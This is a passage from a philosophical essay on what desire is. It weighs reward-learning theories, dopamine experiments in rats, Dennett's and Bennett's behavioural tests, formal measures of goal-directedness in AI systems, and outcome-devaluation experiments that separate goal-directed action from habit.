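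The theory also implies that a creature could have desires even if it was by nature unable to move or feel, so long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. The opposite case seems to be a bigger problem for the theory. Suppose that an injury destroyed a woman's capacity for reward-based learning, but she still missed her daughter and took the train to see her. Schroeder would have to say that she no longer wanted to see her daughter. He would say this because he is looking for whatever in the brain normally causes the actions and feelings we associate with desire, and he believes it is the reward system. The theory therefore depends on this claim about the brain.

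Pober accepts the general approach but identifies desires with what the system expects to be rewarding, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder identify them with what it treats as a reward when it arrives. In his example, Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If her brain was always set up to treat that taste as a reward, Arpaly and Schroeder's view seems to imply that she wanted frog legs before she tried them. They could reply that she had only wanted pleasant tastes and didn't know that frog legs had one. The disagreement matters more for addiction, in which the brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. For Arpaly and Schroeder this is a fault in prediction, so the behaviour it causes doesn't come from the addict's intrinsic desires. If Pober is right, the inflated prediction is itself a desire for the drug.

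### Rats without dopamine

In mammals, the reward system works largely through dopamine released by cells in the midbrain. These cells fire at a cue that predicts a reward but not at a reward the animal already fully expects. An error signal would behave the same way, since an expected reward leaves nothing to learn. This is therefore good evidence for Schroeder's reading.

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) combines a review of the evidence with a new study of rats that had lost their dopamine. Such rats largely stop looking for food and can starve beside a full dish. To test whether they still enjoy food, experimenters put a solution into the rat's mouth and watch its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. The rats without dopamine still showed the usual signs of enjoyment and could still learn new likes and dislikes. Berridge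 and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed neither for enjoying rewards nor for learning to enjoy them. They suggested that it gives rewards "incentive salience", a power to attract the animal and get it moving. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats "liking", "wanting" and learning as three separable components.

The quotation marks around "wanting" are in the original and are needed, because the word here means the pull of a reward or its cue, which an addict may feel towards a drug he would much prefer not to take. A rat's licking may also be a reflex that shows little about what the rat feels.

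With those cautions, the results are awkward for both Schroeder and Morillo. If the rats can still learn from rewards, then by Schroeder's definition they presumably still want food, although they do nothing to get it. He could reply that they have kept only another kind of learning. Pober notes that researchers have questioned whether the dopamine system computes reward, but he says nobody has challenged the idea that the brain predicts reward and corrects its errors. That may save the definition, but it weakens Schroeder's argument that a single brain system causes the action, the pleasure and the learning.

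If several mechanisms underlie what we call desire, the word "desire" may be like "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that science should drop the general category of emotion for this reason. People could still talk about desire, as jewellers still talk about jade, but they would have to say which mechanism they meant when asking whether a rat without dopamine wants food.

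### Programs that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward after each action. Butlin uses Dretske's theory to ask whether such programs are agents. He begins with AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones rather than from rewards. Some pattern inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

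He compares it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it moves its estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward DQN has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and *γ* makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose that climbing a ladder earns no points and DQN values it at 0, but the best move from the top has a value of 10. If *γ* is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. This error raises the value of climbing, so DQN learns to climb for the sake of what it can do afterwards. AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

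Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a learning process that is sensitive to the effects of those outputs. Agency therefore depends on how the system learned. If engineers stop DQN's learning once it plays well, it remains an agent, because its past learning still explains its moves. A second program that learned to copy DQN's moves from a list of correct answers would not be an agent, even though it would play identically. Language models trained only to predict the next word also do not qualify. Developers now routinely train such models further by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, which removes that obstacle.

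A system may be an agent with a goal and still not have a desire. If DQN represents its score, then Schroeder's definition implies that it wants points while it is learning and stops wanting them when engineers switch the learning off, even though it plays just as well. This seems the wrong place to draw the line. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), Butlin rejects Schroeder's theory for another reason, which is that it fails to separate desires from basic drives, which influence action differently. A reward signal that engineers have fixed in advance looks more like a drive. But in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin allows that programs that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may be capable of acting for reasons.

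Recent work makes the step from reward to desire look harder. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, summarises a 2025 book in which he argues that desires involving feeling are quite distinct from goals, and that many philosophers confuse the two. He also thinks that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions. If so, showing that DQN has a goal would not settle whether it has the kind of desire that moves most people. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what, if anything, in a person corresponds to a program's reward function. This is puzzling partly because whatever supplies the learning signal should be fairly simple, but much of what people want, such as the prosperity of their distant descendants, is hard to detect.

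### What the learner represents

Theories based on function and learning avoid the behaviourists' circle. Arpaly and Schroeder use "reward" to mean whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, rather than something one wants. But Schroeder's definition explains only what makes a state a desire. Because it refers to "representations", it needs another theory to explain what the desire is about. That theory can't be Whyte's second step, which explains the content of beliefs by the success of desires, or the circle would return.

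Dretske's account of representation is a better candidate because it doesn't mention desire. But the state that led the bird to peck occurred with red pellets, small red things and a certain pattern of light, which were always present together during training. The bird would have learned in the same way whichever of them the state represented. Learning can rule out anything that played no part in it, such as Wittgenstein's punch, but when several things were always present together, it can't determine which of them the state represents.

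It can also be unclear whether a representation is a belief or a desire. Butlin points out in an abstract on PhilPeople that we don't know what makes a representation an instruction to do something rather than a description of how valuable doing it would be. The number DQN assigns to climbing the ladder could be either, because it predicts how much reward will follow and also determines whether DQN climbs.

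Finally, suppose someone alters the computer's memory so that DQN receives the highest possible reward whatever happens in the game. DQN may then be getting what it wants, a high reward, or it may be fooled, as Nora would be by a drug that tastes of tea. Its training doesn't settle which, because the reward and the score had always matched until then. Nora's case is clearer because she knows the difference between tea and its taste, and she would probably still make tea after finding out about the drug.

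## When is "it wants this" a better description than a mechanical rule?

The bird that learned to peck at red pellets always encountered the pellets, their colour and a certain pattern of light together, so we can't tell from its training what it was pecking for. We might be able to tell from its other behaviour. If it also digs for buried pellets and follows other birds to where they are feeding, a desire for pellets explains all three behaviours, while a response to red light explains only the pecking. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned this idea into a test of whether an animal wants anything.

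### Bennett's alarm call

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes an animal that makes a certain noise whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle, if the patch fills at least 1 per cent of its view. The patch may simply trigger the noise, or the animal may want its group to be safe, think it sees a predator and call to warn the others. As long as the patch is the only trigger we know of, we don't need the second explanation.

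Suppose we then find that a rustle in the grass, a certain smell and dozens of other things also set off the call. We could write a separate rule for each, but we would start to look for one explanation of them all. Bennett describes three possible outcomes. There may be no such explanation. There may be a single trigger, such as a faint smell that was present every time. Or the occasions may have no sight, sound or smell in common, but each may give the animal evidence that a predator is nearby. In that last case, Bennett says, we are entitled to say that the animal thinks a predator is nearby, because no simpler description covers all the calls.

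Under what Bennett calls the unity condition in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a system has a goal only if some group of its responses can all be explained by saying that it did what it thought would achieve the goal, and no single mechanical rule covers them all. A mechanical rule links one kind of input, defined by its sensory features, to one kind of movement. "Whenever it detects a certain chemical, it brings its tentacles to its mouth" is a mechanical rule. "Whenever it has evidence that it could do something to get food, it does it" is not, because evidence of food can look, sound or smell like almost anything, and getting food can mean running, digging or keeping still.

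A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit fails the test. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and this rule covers everything that "it wants the room at 68" would cover. The body's control of the water in its blood presumably fails too, since the blood's concentration alone drives all the corrections. A chameleon catching flies looks more promising, but it would also fail if a simple link between the fly's position and the direction of the tongue controlled every strike. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react to such a discovery with "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this reaction as evidence for the test.

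Christopher Peacocke objects that, by Bennett's test, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no desire to catch them. Bennett replies that the creature still passes the test if it makes that one kind of movement in response to many kinds of clue. He thinks few people would insist that it wants flies if it always responds to the same kind of clue with the same kind of movement, and that seems right.

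A more serious difficulty is that anyone can join a thousand rules into one long rule with the word "or". Bennett accepts that the test is a matter of degree, and that one mechanism counts against desire while thousands count in favour. To judge the cases in between, we would need some measure of when a list of rules is too long.

Many psychologists follow Morgan's canon, a related rule against crediting an animal with higher mental capacities than its behaviour requires. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett treats the canon as useful advice rather than a deep truth. It works because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple, and it would mislead people on a planet where most weren't. If two explanations predict different behaviour, we should test which prediction is correct.

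### Limits on trading beliefs against desires

If we credit an animal with a strange enough belief, we can make its behaviour fit almost any desire. In Bennett's example, someone proposes that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead.

Bennett rules out such proposals in two ways. First, the beliefs we attribute to an animal have to fit its surroundings and what it can sense in them, and presumably nothing in its experience suggests that screams kill eagles. Second, its desires have to stay fairly constant unless we can discover what changed them, such as a full stomach. So if it wanted to eat an eagle this morning, it should be interested in a dead one this afternoon. An animal whose basic desires changed quickly and without outward signs would be unpredictable, and Bennett thinks evolution has left no such animals.

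The anti-planner hates juice and reliably picks what is worst by her own standards. These limits don't exclude her, because her hatred of juice never changes. The principle that animals do what they think will get them what they want does exclude her, but Bennett regards that principle as true by definition. This is a reasonable claim about the word "want", but it means that observation alone doesn't rule her out.

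The same method can help settle what an animal wants. Suppose it snaps at flies and occasionally at a piece of bark blowing past. It may want flies and sometimes mistake bark for a fly, or it may want small dark things and never be mistaken. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests looking at how it treats flies and bark in other situations. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies. This partly solves the problem that training left open. If the animal never encounters flies or bark in any other way, Bennett accepts that there may be no good reason to prefer either answer.

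The test becomes much harder to pass when the desire is about another animal's mind. A monkey that gives a leopard call might want the others to believe that a leopard is near, or might only want them up a tree. Evidence for the first reading would have to show the others responding in different ways that make sense if a leopard is near, such as running, freezing or digging, depending on where they are. Even then, the caller might just have learned that calling keeps its companions from being eaten. Bennett concludes that the evidence would have to involve a thing with several unrelated uses, which the animals could eat, shelter under or crack coconuts with. Only then would "it wants them to believe that one is nearby" unite behavior that no simpler description could. He suspects that no nonhuman animal will ever give us such evidence.

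Bennett treats the unity condition as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. He imagines that Joe hates about forty cities for forty different reasons, and that by coincidence they are exactly the cities Joe knows whose governments have a ward system. This gives us no reason to expect Joe to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might by chance contain many separate mechanisms that each get it food. "It wants food" would then summarize its past behavior without predicting anything. Bennett therefore adds that something must make the pattern more than a coincidence, and he thinks evolution, learning or a designer could each do so. He also expects further conditions on how the system works inside, but does not try to list them.

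### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He called this approach the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's move this way, we assume it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, work out the most sensible move, and expect the computer to make it. We could instead adopt the physical stance and calculate what the currents in its circuits will do, but the calculation would take far longer than the game.

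According to Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Stich quotes Dennett's remark that we can settle this "pragmatically", without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Read this way, the definition seems to make desire depend on the observer, since what is useful to one person may be useless to another. For example, a being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention desires to predict what an object will do.

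In his essay "True Believers", Dennett imagined a Martian that could predict human behavior from physics alone. In his example, a woman answers the telephone, and we hear her ask her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. We can predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian could predict the same thing, but it would need vastly more information, and our success would look like magic to it. Dennett concluded that the Martian would be missing a pattern that is really there.

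Dennett developed the point in *Real Patterns* (1991), using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a computer switches on and off in steps. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is already on and exactly two are. A five-cell shape called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that an undisturbed glider will move 100 cells along the diagonal in 400 steps, without working out the state of each cell. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even if the description contains some errors. He held that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour.

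This answers part of the charge, because whether a pattern shortens the description of what someone does doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But different observers may accept different amounts of error for a shorter description, and two sets of desires may predict equally well while making different mistakes. Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about which set is correct. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, concludes more mildly that reports of belief describe what someone believes without ever fully specifying it. The same seems true of "Nora wants tea", which doesn't rule out stale tea or tea with arsenic in it.

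Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise Dennett's view as the claim that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Bennett attributes such readings to the word "stance", which suggests that we may adopt one towards anything we like. He points out that Dennett himself says there is a fact about whether something's behaviour shows the right kind of pattern. Bennett recommends dropping the word and adopting the unity condition, which depends on whether a single mechanism produces the behaviour, not on whether anyone has discovered that mechanism.

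Bennett's advice is good, but applying it still depends partly on the observer. Two people can agree on how many mechanisms produce a system's behaviour and disagree about whether that is enough to make a desire the better description, just as they can agree on someone's height and disagree about whether that person is tall.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison between the two kinds of description into a calculation, starting from three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves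 without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

In their calculation, an observer watches a system's moves and considers many possible devices and many possible agents. A device responds directly to its situation. An agent has a goal and usually picks an action that is best for achieving it. Let *D* be the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the devices, and *A* their probability averaged over all the agents. If the observer starts by thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

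*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Suppose the system moves around a grid and can go up, down, left or right. Its possible goals are four balloons of different colours. The observer sees it make eight moves, each the single best move for reaching the magenta balloon.

To work out *A*, let *ε* be the probability that an agent fails to pick a best action. An agent that wants the magenta balloon makes all eight moves with probability (1 − *ε*)⁸. Orseau and colleagues treat every value of *ε* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the average of (1 − *ε*)⁸ over that range is 1/9. Each of the four goals has a prior probability of 1/4, so the magenta goal contributes 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36. The other goals can only add to this, so *A* is at least 1/36.

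*D* depends on the contexts in which the moves occur. A context is what is in front of the system and which move it made last. In each context, a device has some fixed set of probabilities for the four actions, and the observer treats every such set as equally likely. If the system makes the same move eight times in a single context, the observer gives the first a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 8/11. *D* is the product of these, 1/165. If each move occurs in a new context, earlier moves don't help the observer predict the next one, so each has a probability of 1/4, and *D* is (1/4)⁸, or 1/65,536.

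| | All moves alike, in one context | Each move in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (*A*) | at least 1/36 | at least 1/36 |
| Devices (*D*) | 1/165 | 1/65,536 |
| *P*(agent) | at least 165/(165 + 36) ≈ 0.82 | at least 65,536/(65,536 + 36) ≈ 0.999 |

The second column shows Bennett's test in numbers. A single goal accounts for responses to eight different situations, while a device needs a separate rule for each. The first column is harder to accept, because a system that takes eight steps in a straight line is following about the simplest mechanical rule there is, yet it still has at least an 82 per cent chance of being an agent. The probability is that high because the observer considered only four goals. With a hundred equally likely goals, of which only one fitted the moves at all well, *A* would be about 1/900, and the probability of an agent would fall to about 15 per cent.

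Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six paths in a small simulated world. They scored each kind of description by the negative natural log of the probability it assigned to the moves, so a lower score means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
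| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The third path shows that a system need not be efficient to count as an agent. For the fifth path, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Without this, the agent score was 92.14, and the device description would have scored better. Both descriptions fit the random path badly, and its probability of coming from a device was 0.92 only because the device description fit slightly less badly. The system that turned at walls counted as a device partly because "avoid walls" was not on the list of goals, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to describe it as avoiding walls.

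Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on the observer's prior knowledge. One could try to remove this dependence by considering every goal and every device that a computer program could specify, and giving shorter programs more weight. But a device's program could then contain a general planner together with a goal, so calling the system an agent would shorten its description by at most the length of the planner. They suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute, which might be sensible but makes the result depend on the choice of penalty.

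The method also ignores a system's history and inner workings. It would give the same result for DQN and for the program that copies DQN's moves, although Butlin counts only DQN as an agent.

### A goal for everything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) examine what follows if we allow any goal at all, instead of only those on a list. They describe a system by its policy and attribute to it an imagined environment in which an event called success may occur at each step. This environment represents the system's supposed beliefs about its surroundings and need not resemble the real ones. The system supposedly wants success to occur at least once, but never finds out whether it has. We may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other policy would make at least one success more likely in that environment.

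Every system then has at least one permissible interpretation. For example, we can say that a stone believes it cannot succeed whatever it does. All policies are equally good in an environment where success is impossible, so the stone's behavior is already optimal.

We could exclude this interpretation by requiring the system's policy to be the only one that does best given its goal and beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a system meets this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its past inputs and outputs always determine what it does next.

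The proof constructs a suitable environment for any deterministic system. For a thermostat, the environment would supply random temperature readings and give a 3/4 chance of success at each step, as long as the thermostat had so far done exactly what it actually does. After a single departure from that behaviour, it would never succeed again. A thermostat that behaved as usual would be certain to succeed eventually, since its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ. One that went wrong at the first step would have only a 3/4 chance of ever succeeding, and one that first went wrong at the second would have a 15/16 chance. So the thermostat's actual behaviour is the only optimal policy.

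For any system that acts partly at random, there is one that doesn't and does at least as well. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always going left and by always going right, so one of those fixed policies must do at least as well.

This changes if we compare the system only with others that have equally poor memories. For example, suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical-looking exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *p* each time, he gets home with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. This is highest when *p* is one half, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is better than any other policy available to him.

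The theorem rules out two proposed sufficient conditions for desire. The first is that a system has some goal-and-belief interpretation, which is true of everything. The second is that such an interpretation uniquely specifies the system's behaviour, which is true of any deterministic machine, including a broken clock. The second condition isn't necessary either, because a hungry animal that searches partly at random still wants food.

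McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which try to recognise agents by their behaviour. The challenge is less damaging than it sounds, because the thermostat's supposed goal amounts to doing exactly what it does. Stating that goal requires a full description of the thermostat's behaviour, so attributing it doesn't give a shorter description. McGregor and colleagues agree that such an attribution would rarely be useful, and that their framework doesn't yet identify the better ones. But the theorem does show that behavioural tests distinguish between systems only by restricting the goals and beliefs an observer may attribute, so those restrictions need their own justification.

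Their framework also ignores how a belief is expressed. It can't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Someone might believe the first without having thought of the second.

### Measuring how much a goal helps

Instead of sorting systems into agents and devices, one could measure how much a goal improves our predictions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of this kind, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness. For a given utility function and each level of success at it, they find the most random policy that achieves that level. This gives a range of models of what a system with that goal might do, from hopeless to perfect, which assume as little else as possible. They then take whichever model best predicts the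 system and compare it with a uniform guess, which treats all available actions as equally likely:

MEG = max over *β* of the average of Σ [ln *π*ᵦ(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each one, *a* is the action it takes, *n* is the number of actions available, and *π*ᵦ(*a*) is the probability the model gives to *a*. The number *β* sets how reliably the model pursues the goal. With only one decision, *π*ᵦ(*a*) is proportional to exp(*β* × the expected utility of *a*).

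In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and a uniform guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would have the maximum of 0.69, and if it went there half the time, zero. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the result. A system always scores zero for a utility function whose value it can't affect.

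A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a model with a negative *β* predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would suit a definition of desire better, since a mouse that reliably avoids cheese doesn't seem to want it.

They tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along one side. As they made the system's moves more random, its score for the intended goal fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high for the larger area when a program searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The system always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so it looked as if it wanted that part specifically.

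The measure depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, and we allow any utility function over them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is McGregor and colleagues' result in another form. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards things outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. We may also miss a goal because we didn't think to measure the right outcome, so they don't treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goal.

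They prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate one, the system's score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. For example, a rat whose lever presses affect its hunger only by producing sugar pellets must score at least as high for getting pellets as for ending its hunger. So a high score for pellets can't show that the rat wants them for their own sake.

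Two further limits are more practical. Researchers need to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, which they can rarely do with a wild animal. Also, two systems that behave almost identically can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different places.

Even a perfect version of this measure would quantify goal-directed behaviour, not desire. A working thermostat should score close to the maximum for keeping a room at its setting, since at most moments only one switch position serves that goal.

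### Frames and beholders

Two papers from 2025 argue that choices like these are unavoidable. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set for an agent, which they divide into four. They argue that we can't decide whether a system meets any of the four without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

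- An agent needs a boundary. When a person feels her way with a stick, we could draw the boundary at her hand or at the end of the stick.
- An agent must be the source of its actions. In a causal model, whether something counts as the source depends on which variables the model includes.
- An agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and we need some further principle to dismiss this as meaningless.
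- An agent must adapt. A policy with a fixed response to each input adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the policy.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. They leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to future work.

They make a good case that we need to choose a frame, but a weaker one that the choice is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but whether one car is overtaking another isn't a matter of opinion. If every reasonable frame counts the rat as having a goal and the stone as having none, the difference between them is objective enough. Counting the stick in a woman's hand as part of her doesn't change whether she wants a drink. The argument would matter more if equally good frames often led to different answers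 about the same system, which seems likely for thermostats but much less likely for rats.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so a determined search scores the same as wandering about. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole shows the same failing, which affects any measure based on the results of behaviour. In another variation, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, and whether moving towards the hole counts as affecting the outcome depends on how we set up the model.

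The objection about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything that will end its hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Every goal has more specific versions, and if they all predict the same moves in the grid, measuring how well each one predicts the mouse's behaviour won't show which goal it has.

Looking inside the system might help. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model had been trained on feedback about every word in each text or only one or a few. It worked fairly well even on models trained with a different set of problems. But they used sparse feedback as a stand-in for having a goal, and it is doubtful that getting feedback on fewer words makes a model any more likely to want something.

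In a more direct test, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about desire, since a network that sorts points into two groups isn't pursuing anything, and a better method of reading the weights might have succeeded. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task, whatever its goal was. If animal brains generally work this way, a search for a brain state that represents cheese could find nothing, even in a mouse that is on its way to get cheese.

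How well a model fits a system depends on the system as well as on the model, since no choice of model will make the position of some cheese a good predictor of what a stone does. A score for goal-directedness therefore reveals something about the system itself, contrary to Rajcic and Søgaard's inference that it reveals only how well a model fits. Their examples do show that watching a mouse in one grid can't tell us which of several overlapping goals it has. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might continue to predict its behaviour when someone changes its circumstances, while spurious ones would not. If an experimenter replaced the cheese with a block of yellow wax, for example, a mouse that wanted cheese should soon stop running to it, but a mouse that only wanted to reach something yellow should carry on.

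## Which experiments separate acting for a goal from acting out of habit?

If an experimenter replaces the cheese at the end of a corridor with wax, a mouse will probably stop running there eventually, even if it never wanted cheese. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. An animal that learned only in this way would run because it saw the corridor and stop after enough runs without a reward. It wouldn't need to expect or want cheese.

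People also act out of habit. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of turning on a light. Someone may do it because she wants to read and knows what the switch does, or just because she has walked into a dark room. If it is only a habit, she may keep flicking the switch after it has broken. Psychologists would call her action goal-directed only if she did it to get light. They use the term more narrowly than engineers, who apply it to thermostats even though a thermostat has no knowledge of what its heater does.

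### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that an animal's action must meet before we can justifiably explain it by a belief and a desire. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal values that outcome now (the desire criterion). A later definition of Dickinson's, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, adds that the belief and desire must interact "in a way that rationalizes the action". This excludes a rat that gets so excited at the thought of sugar that it falls on the lever.

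The criteria mention knowledge and value, so the definition of desire is still circular. But they suggest experiments that do for rats some of what Ramsey's bets did for people. An experimenter can separately change how much a rat values the pellets and what the lever does.

### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the pellets. A typical experiment has three steps:

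1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenter removes the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds of this, the rat leaves the pellets alone.
3. The lever comes back but no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

No pellets arrive in the third step because, if they did, the rat could discover that pressing now brings something nasty, and even a creature of pure habit would gradually stop. Without pellets, a rat that presses less must be combining what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the pellets.

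The first results were negative. As Nelson reports, C. D. Adams (1980) gave rats one session in which every lever press earned a pellet, and then four half-hour sessions in which a pellet became available about once a minute. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed as much in a test without pellets as rats that hadn't. They pressed less only when the lever delivered pellets again, which showed that they did dislike them.

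Adams and Dickinson got a positive result in 1981 using two kinds of food. Each rat earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other free. Some rats then fell ill after eating the earned food, and others after eating the free food. In a test without food, the rats that had gone off the earned food pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because every rat had been ill and had gone off one of the foods.

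In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training and found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The rats with more training kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. This is the classic evidence that an action can become a habit with practice.

Dickinson argued that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much it gets, so practice itself may not be the cause. A rat that presses at a steady rate no longer finds out what happens when it presses less. Some reward schedules also provide little correlation from the start. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat gets roughly one pellet a minute whether it presses 10 times a minute or 30. If one press in ten delivers a pellet, the rat gets one pellet a minute at the slower rate and three at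 the faster. This may explain why, in 1980, Adams found habits so early in training. In Nelson's experiments, rats with long training became sensitive to the value of the food again when the schedule or the size of the reward changed, which supports Dickinson's idea.

Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, built the idea into a simulation in which a goal-directed system and a habit system add their effects. The simulation accounts for the influence of the schedule and the amount of training, and for the difference between training on one response and on a choice of two. If they are right, a rat's pressing may be partly an action and partly a habit, because both systems contribute to it at the same time.

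A gentler way to devalue a food is to let the rat eat its fill of it. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. The rats then ate as much as they liked of one food. When they were offered the lever and the chain together, with no food from either, they preferred the action that had earned the other food. Both foods relieve hunger, so a rat that wanted only to be less hungry would have had no reason to prefer one action. The result doesn't separate a desire for a food such as sucrose from a desire for its taste, because a rat that is tired of one is tired of the other.

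A rat could pass the devaluation test without meeting the belief criterion. It might approach the lever because it associates the sight of it with pellets, and lose interest in the lever once pellets disgust it. It would then press less without knowing that pressing causes anything. Dickinson and Pérez therefore require that the effect of devaluation depend on the connection between the action and its outcome. In 1996, Dickinson and others trained rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both pushes involved the same pole, so its appearance can't explain which push declined.

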